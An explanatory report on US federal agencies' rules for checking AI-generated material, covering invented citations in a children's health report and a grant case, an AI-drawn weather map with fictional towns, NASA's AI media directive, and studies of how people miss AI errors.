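The Information Quality Act, a short passage in a spending law, told OMB to write guidelines on the quality, objectivity, utility and integrity of the information that agencies publish. It also lets "affected persons" ask an agency to correct its information and appeal if the agency refuses. A pediatrician could have written to the department that the asthma study did not exist and asked it to withdraw the figure. In 2019, OMB told agencies to respond to such requests within 120 days, considerably longer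 than NOTUS took to report the problem. Courts offer little help after a refusal, because a federal appeals court ruled in a 2006 case about the health effects of salt that the act gives nobody a legal right to accurate information.

The act's definition of an agency includes the Executive Office of the President. But courts have read a similar definition in the Freedom of Information Act to exclude bodies that only advise the president, and the commission could claim that it only advises. The pediatrician would have a better chance with the health department. OMB's guidelines cover information whose distribution an agency sponsors, and she could argue that the department sponsored the report's distribution by announcing it in a press release.

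**OMB's peer review bulletin**, issued in December 2004, requires agencies to have qualified specialists review influential scientific information before publishing it. The requirements are stricter for a scientific assessment that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, or that is novel, controversial or precedent-setting. The agency then generally has to use reviewers from outside its own staff, and publish their report and its response. Kennedy wrote that the federal government had never "taken a position on public health like this", which suggests that the children's health report was precedent-setting.

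If the bulletin applied, the report probably belonged in the group that requires stricter peer review, but no such review appears to have been published. Lee (2025), in *MAHA Report's Fake Citations A Red Flag For Experts*, reported experts' concern that the department was departing from standard process. An agency head can waive the bulletin's requirements for a compelling reason, and a 100-day deadline might have served as one. A peer reviewer who specialized in childhood asthma might well have questioned the study attributed to Farber because she had never heard of it.

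**The gold standard science order**, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", came one day after the report's original release. President Trump signed it on 23 May, partly in response to what he described as a loss of trust in science. It sets out nine principles, including that science should be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, and subject to unbiased peer review. On 23 June, Kratsios issued guidance on applying them. The order is addressed to agency heads and their employees, so it is again doubtful that it applies to a commission. But the deletion of the correction notes six days after the signing is hard to reconcile with the principle of being open about error.

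All these rules depend on officials enforcing them against their own superiors or colleagues. OMB and OSTP oversee the peer review bulletin, and the directors of both sat on the commission. Under the order, each agency head picks the senior appointee who handles alleged violations, so a complaint to the health department would go to someone Kennedy chose. In practice, the errors stood for a week and were corrected after a reporter phoned or e-mailed an epidemiologist.

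### What happened when the department's citations reached a court

In June 2026 the same department announced new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Applicants had to teach "body literacy", which the department defined as understanding how a healthy body works. Two county governments and two nonprofits sued, and said in one of their declarations that five of the seven articles the department had cited could not be found as cited. Two of the five seemed to be completely invented, and the other three had titles similar to those of real articles in other journals.

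Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia temporarily blocked the new policy on 19 August in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). He wrote that the department had cited studies that seemed either not to exist or not to support its claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not establish whether anyone had used AI.

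The nonexistent studies take up only one passage of the 61-page opinion, although HealthDay (2026) presented the ruling as mainly about them. Cooper also objected to vague terms such as "normalizing" sexual activity and to the lack of evidence for teaching only abstinence. The department might well have lost even if every citation had been real.

The ruling does show when a court can intervene. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to act reasonably and explain their decisions, and people can sue over decisions that affect them. The counties could sue because the conditions determined whether they could get money. The commission's 2025 report set no conditions, so it would be difficult to challenge in the same way, even though other officials might rely on it when they set conditions.

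The department also can't claim it lacked time to check, because there were only seven references. If the declaration is right, someone who looked up two at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding a problem (1 − 2/7 × 1/6 ≈ 0.95).

### Whether publishing invented citations is misconduct

House Energy and Commerce Democrats wrote that the first version of the children's health report "undoubtedly" contained fabrication and falsification under the gold standard order. "Undoubtedly" is hard to defend, though the accusation is serious.

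The order defines misconduct much as the federal research misconduct policy of 2000 does, as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing or reviewing research, or in reporting its results. Fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification means manipulating the research, or changing or leaving out data, so that the record no longer represents the research accurately. Honest error and differences of opinion don't count as misconduct.

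The 2000 policy also sets three conditions for a finding of misconduct. The conduct must depart significantly from accepted practice in the field, the person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and the evidence must show that the allegation is more likely true than not. In 2024 the health department revised its own rules for research that its public health agencies support. Those rules define recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

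The case for recklessness starts with how well known the risk was. By May 2025, judges had been punishing lawyers for citing cases invented by ChatGPT for almost two years. Anyone who knew that a chatbot had supplied the references and released them without clicking on the links looks indifferent to that risk. The strongest example is the asthma reference, which attached a specific result, 25–40%, to a study that nobody had carried out. When the White House replaced it with a real study, the figure disappeared. Céline Gounder, a medical contributor to CBS News, called the errors "really unethical behavior" and rejected the idea that they were only sloppy.

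On the other side, a false reference does not always mean a false result. The figures attributed to Keyes were fairly close to the ones KFF had published, so that footnote may have given an invented source for a roughly correct claim. That is still bad practice, but it is further from making up data. Whether the commission was doing research is also debatable. It was summarizing other people's studies to support a policy, and a misconduct office could reasonably conclude that the definition doesn't cover that. Finally, recklessness depends on what a particular person knew. An editor who received a finished list of references from a colleague may not have known that a chatbot had produced it.

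The argument for recklessness is the better one for anyone who knew where the references came from, but "careless" seems fairer for a commissioner who approved the report without knowing. Nobody outside the government can tell who belongs in which group, because the drafts and prompts that Lynch and the other Democrats requested have not been published. No one has been named, and a misconduct inquiry has to start with a named person.

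By 2026, the department's staff could no longer claim to be unaware that false references might end up in an official document, because members of Congress had questioned the secretary about that a year earlier. If an official used a chatbot to find the "body literacy" studies and then didn't look them up, it would be very hard to call that an honest error.

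## AI-generated images at the National Weather Service and NASA

In January 2026 a local office of the National Weather Service posted a forecast map with invented towns on it. The towns were easier to notice than the children's health commission's invented studies, which were in footnotes. Anyone could have checked the towns against a road atlas in a minute, but the map stayed online for about two days.

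The Weather Service had no published rule on making such a map with AI. NASA had issued a detailed directive on AI-generated images less than four months earlier. The directive doesn't bind the Weather Service, which is part of the Commerce Department, but applying it to the map gives some idea of which rules would have helped.

### The Missoula wind map

The Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for the Camas Prairie in Idaho, captioned "Hold onto your hats!", on Saturday 3 January 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1332*. The map showed a 10% chance of high winds in "Orangeotild" and weaker gusts just to the south in "Whata Bod", Mellen reported in *‘Whata Bod’* (2026) for the Washington Post. Neither town exists, nor do a handful of the other places on the map.

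Erica Grow Cei, a Weather Service spokeswoman, told Mellen that a local office had used AI to create a base map, the background of borders and towns on which forecasters display their data. By her account, AI did not produce the forecast itself. The headlines of Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns* and Tangermann's *National Weather Service Uses AI to Generate Forecasts* nevertheless describe the forecasts as AI-generated.

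Some accounts also get other details wrong. VICE's *An AI-Generated NWS Map Hallucinated Fake Towns in Idaho* described puzzled "Ohio residents", though the map showed Idaho. Accounts that mention a snowfall forecast or an office other than Missoula are also wrong. Idaho has two Camas Prairies almost 300 kilometres apart, which may add to the confusion. The Missoula office forecasts for the northern one, around the town of Grangeville.

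In the comments on Slashdot's *An AI-Generated NWS Map Invented Fake Towns In Idaho*, one reader guessed that "Orangeotild" was a garbled "Grangeville". Another objected that Grangeville was hundreds of miles from the Camas Prairie, but that reader had probably looked up the southern Camas Prairie. The guess is plausible because both names contain "range" as their second through sixth letters, though nobody at the agency has confirmed it.

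It is not known who first noticed the errors. VICE credited "eagle-eyed observers" without naming any. The office deleted the map on Monday 5 January, the same day Mellen's newspaper contacted officials about it. It is unclear from her report which happened first.

Cei said the office had "quickly corrected" the map. But according to Tangermann, the map forecast gusty winds "tonight", so by Monday it was out of date and the correction was no use to anyone who had relied on the forecast. Cei also described the town names as "illegible", but they were legible, and a reader could have looked for them on a real map. Gizmodo wrote that the replacement still looked AI-generated, with fewer errors. If so, the office made the correction with the same method that had produced the mistakes.

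Before Missoula's map, the office in Rapid City, South Dakota, had posted a similar one. Its wind map of 25 November 2025 had misspelled place names and the logo of Gemini, Google's AI model. The Weather Service did not confirm to Mellen that AI had made it, but the logo leaves little doubt. The Rapid City map was still online when Gizmodo wrote about Missoula's.

### What the Weather Service's rules require

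According to Cei, the agency's staff do not commonly use AI for public-facing content, but they are not prohibited from doing so. She said the agency would evaluate the results and stop using AI where it was not effective. She did not say who would do the evaluating, or whether anyone had approved this use beforehand. (The Commerce Department's compliance plan reserves approval of AI uses for its chief information officer.)

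The main published rule for such posts is the National Weather Service's *Social Media* (2023), a policy directive that does not mention AI. It requires official accounts to present "scientifically accurate" information and makes headquarters and field directors responsible for their offices' compliance. Local offices produce and post their own content as a routine shift duty. The directive does not require a second person to review a graphic before it is posted, so the forecaster on shift may well draft, review and approve it alone.

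National communications staff can have a post removed, but only in extreme circumstances and usually through the director responsible for the office. That arrangement makes sense for local weather, because forecasters in Missoula know more about wind on the Camas Prairie than headquarters staff do. It also means that nobody outside the office was likely to see the map before the public did.

John Sokich, who retired from the Weather Service in January 2025 after 45 years, told Mellen that the agency's policy is to label experimental products and that he thought the missing label was "just an oversight". A label would have been more honest, but "experimental" usually means that a format is being tested, and few readers would take it as a warning that the towns might not exist.

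Staff shortages may have played a part. Hundreds of employees left the Weather Service in the year before the map appeared. Tangermann put the losses at around 550 jobs and said many roles remained unfilled. The agency's parent, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), promised to refill many of the posts by September. No published account connects the map to a particular vacancy, but a short-staffed office has more reason to try a tool that saves time and fewer people to check the result.

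The agency does not appear to have published a rule on AI-generated graphics since the incident, but some of its staff disclose their use of AI in documents. The cover of *Office of Modeling and Development (OMD) AI/ML Modeling Strategy* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has a notice that people reviewed and extensively edited all the AI contributions. The notice omits the word "of" where it describes the document as produced "with the assistance Generative AI".

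### Why image generators misspell and misplace towns

Ordinary mapping software stores each town as a name with a latitude and longitude. Grangeville lies at about 116.12° west. On a simple map 1,000 pixels wide that runs from 117° to 115° west, the software calculates how far from the left edge to put the dot:

x = 1,000 × (117 − 116.12) ÷ (117 − 115) = 440 pixels

It calculates the vertical position from the latitude and prints the stored name beside the dot. The name is wrong only if someone entered it incorrectly in the database.

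An image generator does not normally consult such a database. Many generators use diffusion, in which a model is trained to remove random noise from captioned pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's prompt. The result looks like a map because the training pictures included many maps, with borders, dots, and short words next to the dots. But the model forms those words as shapes, as it does rivers, and a shape can resemble a town's name without spelling one. The part of the system that processes the prompt often handles whole words or pieces of words, so it may also pass on little information about individual letters.

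Newer image generators spell much better, especially when the prompt includes the exact words for a headline. A base map is harder because it has many small labels, and when a user asks only for a map of the Camas Prairie, the model has to supply the place names.

The model can also misplace towns, because it does not calculate where a dot belongs. Suppose it spelled Grangeville correctly but drew the town 30 kilometres too far south. For a forecast, that would be a worse error than "Orangeotild", because residents would read the forecast for somewhere else and nobody would find the map odd enough to report.

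A forecaster who knows the weather thoroughly could still miss either mistake. She focuses on the wind figures, which change every day and must be right. The background normally comes from software that draws the same towns every time, so she has had no reason to proofread it. AI shifted the likely errors from the figures she checks to the background. "Orangeotild" also has roughly the length and shape of a town's name, so it could pass a quick look.

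Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Mellen that people who haven't been trained to check for hallucinations, including in location names and logos, would not realize they were making a mistake. Training would help, but so would choosing the right tool, which was Salvagnini's first instruction to NASA's staff. An AI image generator is a poor choice for a map of Idaho because it invents plausible shapes, while the locations of the state's towns are already in a database.

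This forecast was mild, so the harm was mostly to the agency's reputation. Chris Gloninger, a former broadcast meteorologist, doubted that anyone would use generative AI for a high-impact event. He may be right, but his prediction is not a rule against it. He and Wardle also worried that people would confuse the map with AI weather models, which calculate forecasts from atmospheric data and which NOAA had expanded in December. The headlines about AI-generated forecasts suggest the worry was justified.

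### NASA's directive on AI-generated media

NASA's *Policy on Use of Authentic, Human-created and Artificial Intelligence-Generated Media* (2025), an interim directive with an expiry date, took effect on 15 September 2025. It covers images, audio and video in NASA's public communications and in its scientific and technical information, which includes research reports. Contractors and partners must follow it, and it also applies to stock photographs and other material from outside NASA.

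The directive sorts media into four categories.

| Category | What it is | Marking | Typical credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | Recorded from the real world with minimal processing; includes scientific visualization of data | Nature and source | NASA and the person who recorded it |
| Human-created | Art, animation or music made without generative AI | Nature and source | NASA and the person who made it |
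| AI-assisted | A person makes the substantive creative decisions and AI helps | Label and embedded metadata | NASA and the person responsible |
| AI-generated | AI contributes substantive content | Label, permanent watermark and embedded metadata | "AI Generated" or similar |

Staff must use authentic media when possible. They may use the other three categories only when authentic media are unavailable, or to show something that no camera or instrument can record, such as a future mission. The directive does not rank those three, which is surprising in a document that stresses "genuine human expertise". An artist's painting of a distant planet therefore has no priority over an AI-generated image.

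NASA requires AI-generated media to carry both a watermark and metadata, and makes anyone who reuses a picture responsible for keeping them. A watermark is part of the picture, so it survives a screenshot, but someone can crop it out. Metadata is information stored in the file, such as the tool and the date, and can hold far more detail, but a screenshot loses it and many social media sites strip it.

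A watermark does not make an image accurate. Rapid City's map had Gemini's logo in the corner, which works as a watermark, but town names on it were still misspelled.

The typical credit for an AI-assisted picture names the person responsible for it, but the credit for an AI-generated picture may not name anyone. Readers therefore learn the least about who is accountable when AI contributed the most. NASA can presumably trace who was responsible internally, but it could easily add "reviewed by" and a name to the credit.

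AI-generated media must be scientifically accurate, and subject matter experts must review them. NASA also bans three uses of AI tools:

- impersonating NASA personnel or altering their likeness;
- depicting events that people could reasonably mistake for real NASA activities;
- adding NASA's logo or seal without explicit approval from the head of communications or a designee.

NASA also requires expert review of AI tools that improve real photographs, and treats a significantly modified photograph as no longer authentic. If software enlarges a picture to four times its width and height, the result has sixteen times as many pixels, and the software has to estimate most of them. Older methods blend neighbouring pixels, which makes the picture blurry. AI methods fill in detail resembling their training data, and may add rocks to a Martian landscape.

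The chief AI officer enforces the directive and keeps the list of approved tools. The head of communications is responsible for compliance in public materials, and another official for compliance in research publications. Their offices check compliance through regular reviews, but the directive sets no penalties. By July 2026, NASA's *AI Inventory* page listed Kevin Murphy as acting chief AI officer.

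### Text and self-review

The directive does not apply to text-only documents. If a NASA scientist uses AI to write a public report on drought and to draw a cross-section of an aquifer for it, the directive requires an expert to review the drawing and its caption, but not the paragraph that explains the drawing. If she removes the drawing, the directive no longer applies to the report.

The exclusion is understandable, since the policy comes from a communications office worried about fake photographs. NASA's writers still have rules to follow. Research publications have their own approval process, and the directive refers staff to separate guidance from the chief AI officer. But that guidance is on an internal website, so outsiders can't tell whether it requires anyone to check AI-written text.

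Internal material is also exempt, so an engineer could put an AI-generated diagram of a damaged wing into a safety briefing without a watermark or an expert review, even though managers might base a decision on it. After the Columbia accident, this exemption seems more serious than the one for press releases.

The second gap is that a subject matter expert who generates an image may also review it. The expert knows what the picture was meant to show and can easily see that instead of what is there. Self-review does have practical advantages, since the expert may know the subject better than anyone else available and a second review of every illustration would be slow. USGS, by contrast, requires at least two reviewers from outside the project for its reports.

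An AI-generated image can also contain errors outside its reviewer's expertise. A geologist can judge the rock layers in a cross-section but may not notice that the scale bar is wrong or that the river is on the wrong side of the town. It would be reasonable for her to review the rocks and for a colleague to check everything else, which might take five minutes.

### How the directive would have applied to the Missoula map

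If the Weather Service's staff had worked for NASA, the map would almost certainly have counted as AI-generated. The forecaster supplied the wind figures, but AI drew the geography, which is substantive content.

| Requirement | Application to the map | Would it have stopped the map? |
|---|---|---|
| Use authentic media when possible | Mapping software could plot the real towns | Yes, if staff followed it |
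| Use only approved tools | The agency has not named the tool | Only if the tool was unapproved |
| Watermark, metadata and label | News reports mention none on this map | No, though a label might have prompted a closer look |
| Expert review for accuracy | A forecaster would qualify as an expert on wind | Yes with a second reader who checked the towns; doubtful with self-review |
| No depiction of false agency activities | The forecast was real and the geography was not | Probably not |
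| Approval for AI-made graphics with the agency's logo | Depends on whether the graphic had one | Possibly, because another person would have seen it |
| Expert review of enhanced photographs | There was no photograph to enhance | No |

The preference for authentic media is the most useful of these because it applies before anyone types a prompt. A forecaster who follows it makes the map with mapping software, so nobody has to catch a misspelled town afterward. This depends on a plotted map counting as authentic. It seems to, since NASA includes scientific visualization of data in that category and the map is drawn from real coordinates. If the map counted only as human-created, the directive would not give it priority over the AI version.

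Expert review is less dependable. The Weather Service already required its posts to be scientifically accurate, and the forecaster presumably believed this one was. NASA's rule adds a review but lets people review their own work. Self-review would have been the obvious choice for a small office on a Saturday.

A watermark would mainly have helped readers. Someone who saw "AI-generated" next to "Whata Bod" could have guessed at once what had gone wrong and would have had less reason to doubt the forecast itself.

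### After September 2026

The directive was due to expire on 15 September 2026. In late April, NASA's public list of policy documents showed no extension for it, but did show extensions for several other interim directives, including a second year for *Public Web Experience* (2024). NASA may have renewed the media directive later or absorbed it into a permanent policy, but it does not appear to have published either change.

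If NASA did neither, the requirements for watermarks and expert review have lapsed. In May 2026, NASA still listed its older directive on releasing audiovisual products, so staff would have rules for pictures, but not the ones written specifically for AI.

### AI-written text in research proposals

NASA treats AI-written text in research proposals quite differently. According to Marshall University's *NASA Guidance on the Use of Generative AI in Proposals and Reports*, a summary for the university's researchers, the part of NASA that funds science does not prohibit generative AI in proposals or grant reports, but it discourages unacknowledged use. Applicants have to cite the tool, its version, the date and time, and how they used it. USGS has a similar requirement for its authors. Applicants may not put export-controlled or other sensitive information into public AI systems.

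The applicants remain responsible for the accuracy and authenticity of everything they submit. They must also acknowledge professional human writers, which is a sensible parallel because in both cases reviewers may want to know how much of the proposal the scientists wrote themselves.

| | Images in NASA's public and research material | Text in proposals and grant reports |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Only when authentic media are unavailable or cannot show the subject | Permitted |
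| Disclosure | Label, watermark and metadata | Citation in the references |
| Check for accuracy | Subject matter expert, possibly the person who made it | The research team |

Some of the difference is reasonable. People treat a NASA photograph as evidence that something happened, and a convincing fake could damage trust in the real ones. A proposal is an argument for funding, and expert reviewers read it sceptically before NASA funds it.

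That explanation fits grant reports less well, because they describe results. An AI-generated sentence stating that an instrument survived a test at −120°C can mislead an engineer as badly as an AI-generated picture of the test. Under these rules, the picture would need a watermark if NASA published it, while the sentence would need only an entry in the references, and only the team that wrote the report would have to check it.

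## What experiments show about people checking AI output

NASA leaves research teams to check the AI-written sentences in their own grant reports. USGS, the Department of Energy and the FDA also rely on people to catch AI mistakes. Researchers have tested how well people do this by planting errors in AI output and counting how many go uncaught. Most of their subjects were doctors, and nobody appears to have published such an experiment on government agency scientists. Doctors are a reasonable stand-in because they are highly trained, often short of time, and answerable for what they sign.

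### How automation bias works

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as by repeating a citation that a chatbot invented. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the tool did not flag, such as a chatbot's leaving out the most recent study.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Those with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer errors.

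*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a common measure that counts the cases in which someone gives a right answer, sees wrong advice and switches to it. This measure fits AI drafting poorly because people often have no first answer. A hydrologist who asks a chatbot for a literature review, for example, has no answer of her own to switch from or to compare with the draft. Experiments in which people approve a finished draft are closer to her situation.

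### Four experiments with doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which doctors could consult ChatGPT advice that researchers had altered. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar 2026 trial that added accuracy ratings. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* and Epocrates summarize a study in which Biro and colleagues had American doctors edit AI-drafted replies to patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that used mammograms.

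| Participants | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training (2025) | Diagnose 6 fictitious cases in 75 minutes, with errors in the advice on 3 | Physicians who got advice without errors | Average score of 73.3%, against 84.9% |
| 72 AI-trained physicians (2026) | Assess 6 cases, with errors in the advice on 3 | Physicians who saw no accuracy ratings | Ratings raised scores by 7.6 points |
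| 20 primary care physicians (2025) | Edit 18 drafted replies, 4 of them with errors | None | Only 5 to 7 of the 20 dealt with an error adequately |
| 27 radiologists (2023) | Rate 50 mammograms, with wrong suggestions on 12 | The same radiologists with correct suggestions | Correct ratings fell from about 80% to between 20% and 46% |

The adjusted gap of 14 points in the Pakistan trial understates the effect of the errors, because only half the cases contained them. If both groups did equally well on the other half, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they occurred. ChatGPT use was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups used it. The trial was small, and advice that is wrong in half the cases is much worse than a current model's would be. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether bad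 advice is worse than none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that it is, because their accuracy fell well below its usual level when the AI advice was wrong.

Biro's experiment is the most relevant to government reports because the doctors were approving prose. Given a faulty draft, 7 to 9 of the 20 doctors (35% to 45%) sent it unchanged. But 13 to 15 left the error in place or corrected it inadequately, so several must have edited a draft without fixing the error. Editing is therefore weak evidence of checking, including for the Weather Service's modelling strategy, which carries a notice that people "extensively edited" the AI contributions. Three quarters of the doctors thought the drafts were safe. The experiment had no comparison group, though, so they might have missed as many errors in replies drafted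 by a nurse.

The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. An official whose first ten chatbot summaries were correct is in a similar position. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists still rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly, compared with 19.8% for the least experienced. The AI was simulated and the errors were frequent, so these percentages don't apply to a real clinic.

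### What training, warnings and time changed

The physicians in the Pakistan trial still missed some errors after 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The training may have helped them catch others, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. No federal rule requires nearly as much training for ordinary uses.

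Knowing the subject makes people slightly better at catching AI errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged tutoring decisions, some of which had wrong AI labels attached. When the label was wrong, tutors agreed with it 66% of the time and members of the public 75.5% of the time.

A standing warning such as Elsa's "can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't show readers which answers to check. Doctors in the 2026 trial saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. The trial tested these together, but the case-by-case signals seem more likely to have caused the improvement, since they directed attention to particular answers.

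Asking the tool to explain its answer is less dependable. Explanations can make people rely on AI more, according to *Trusting the Tool*, and they help mainly when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. The hydrologist could do this with almost no effort by writing down what she expects the nitrate trend to be, and why, before she runs the chatbot's code.

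The evidence on how time pressure affects checking is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that the effect may depend on the task. Officials can't check studies they don't have time to open, as the arithmetic for Elsa showed, but extra time may not help much if they already believe the AI's answer.

### The consultants who could not see the limit

Salvagnini's rule assumes that people can tell which jobs suit a tool. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this with 758 management consultants and GPT-4, then the leading model. On tasks within the model's ability, it improved performance by as much as 40%, according to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*

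The researchers also designed a business problem to which the model would give a convincing wrong answer. One of them, Ethan Mollick, wrote on One Useful Thing that consultants solved it 84% of the time without AI and 60–70% of the time with it. The lower figure came from the group that also received brief training in using the tool.

"Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" describes the boundary of GPT-4's abilities as jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. The consultants could not tell which side their task was on, and the model's fluent answer did not help them. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well solve the problem they were given. Ethan Mollick, a co-author, admitted that even then it was difficult to find a task the model could not do. The experiment is therefore little guide to where the boundary is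 today, but it is still a good reason to doubt that users can find it by instinct.

### Invented citations that passed peer review

In the experiments, researchers planted the errors. Published papers offer a natural test, because readers can check whether a cited work exists. Several groups have counted invented citations in papers from major conferences on machine learning (NeurIPS and ICLR) and language technology (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP), which use peer review much as journals do.

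*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers. GPTZero, which sells a citation checker, published its own results in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues). *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) used different software to check papers from the same conference. The chairs of ACL 2026 checked papers they had already accepted.

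| Conference | Papers with invented citations | Counting method |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 20 of 7,236 (0.28%) | Database search, then a person confirmed each paper |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | 275 of 10,606 (2.59%) | The same |
| NeurIPS 2025 (GPTZero) | 51 or 53 of 4,841 (about 1%) | Software flagged citations it could not find online; a person confirmed 100 |
| NeurIPS 2025 (Russinovich and colleagues) | About 1 in 20, with at least two each | Software searched several databases, then the web |
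| ACL 2026 | Over 100 accepted papers | Software flagged citations and senior reviewers confirmed them |

(GPTZero's announcement gives both 51 and 53.)

Sakai and colleagues explain their method in the most detail. Software extracted about 740,000 references and kept those that mentioned an ACL conference or arXiv, a site for preprints. It compared each title with the titles in several databases using

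similarity = 1 − d ÷ (length of the longer title)

where d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other. A reference became suspect if no title scored at least 0.9, so a 60-character title could differ by six characters and still pass. This produced suspects in 2,950 papers. People then searched for them and confirmed an invented citation in 295 papers, or 10%. Many of the false alarms came from errors in extracting the references from the PDFs and from the crudeness of comparing titles letter by letter. The count is a minimum, because the software ignored references to other journals and the researchers gave papers the benefit of the doubt.

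The two NeurIPS figures differ by a factor of about five. GPTZero published only examples that a person had confirmed and nobody had reported before, and it claims to have found hundreds more. Russinovich and colleagues also count real papers whose author lists are substantially wrong, and call their cases "likely". The true share is probably above 1%, but how far above depends on how many of the likely cases a manual check would confirm. GPTZero has a commercial interest in a large number, but it printed every example so that readers could check.

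Some of those examples needed no expertise to spot. One accepted paper cited "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another cited "Firstname Lastname and Others". At least three reviewers had evaluated each paper.

The reviewers probably didn't check the references. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 97 researchers and found that 76.7% of reviewers do not thoroughly check references. The sample is small, but the finding fits the USGS instructions, which don't mention references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) points out that the authors and reviewers at NeurIPS are experts in the systems that invent citations. Their knowledge of the tool's limitations did not help on the papers where nobody opened the links.

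Medical research has a lower but rising rate of fabricated references. According to *Hallucination Detector* (2026), an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers found a fabricated reference in 1 of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and 1 of every 277 in early 2026.

Every method described so far requires deciding whether a particular citation is invented. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) avoids this by measuring the share of references not found in any database and subtracting the share that were not found before language models were common. Typing errors and obscure sources occur in both periods, so they should roughly cancel out. The result is only a total, so it can't be used to correct a particular paper.

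### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Reviewers also have to cope with volume, and the best data on that come from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to complete twice as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they are added.

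The company got close to its target after ten months. By then AI had written about 90% of the changes, according to the company's own labels. The number of changes had grown by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before.

| Share of all changes | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
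| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number that people commented on in writing rose from roughly 39 to 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) stayed flat or fell slightly. This is evidence against a collapse in quality, because reverts should have become more common if hurried reviewers had let through many changes that soon broke the product.

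The flat share of changes reverted is much weaker evidence that the code was as good as before. Somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, and people were now looking at less of the code. Because the total grew, a flat share also means more reverts, which rose 1.4 times per developer while changes rose 1.8 times. He and colleagues add that reverts do not capture incidents, undiscovered defects or code that will be hard to maintain, and that they cannot rule out a loss of quality. The chatbot's code in the nitrate example dropped the low values without any error message, so nobody would have reverted it. An agency that judges its AI-assisted reports by counting retractions would also miss errors that nobody had noticed.

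This was one company, with unlimited AI budgets and an ambitious target, but review has become thinner elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on AI-assisted changes, and to 46% on other changes. Some of those other changes may also have used AI without leaving a trace. If not, AI output is also taking up attention that reviewers used to give to their colleagues' own work.

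### Green, Elish and the case for naming someone

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that governments adopt error-prone algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them. In his view, people can't do this reliably, so the condition removes little of the harm. But it makes the algorithm look safe, which reduces scrutiny of the decision to adopt it and lets the agency "shirk accountability" by pointing to the overseer. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before relying on them to do so.

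Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, described how that overseer can become a *moral crumple zone*, taking the blame for a failure they had little control over and so protecting the technology and the institution behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This could have happened at the software company. If a faulty change had caused a serious outage, the record would have shown the name of the reviewer who approved it without comment, but not that of the officer who doubled the volume.

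The best argument for naming a responsible person is that this person has a reason to check the work, and that the public then has someone who can correct the record. Experiments on incentives partly support the claim about checking. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), participants accepted an AI suggestion without attempting the problem 50.5% of the time. A fixed bonus for solving problems themselves cut this to 13%. However, some participants collected the bonus by copying the AI's answer and claiming it as their own, much as an author could sign a USGS model statement without opening the studies. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with money at stake asked for AI advice less often and gave more correct answers, but were still far less willing to admit ignorance than people who had no AI to ask.

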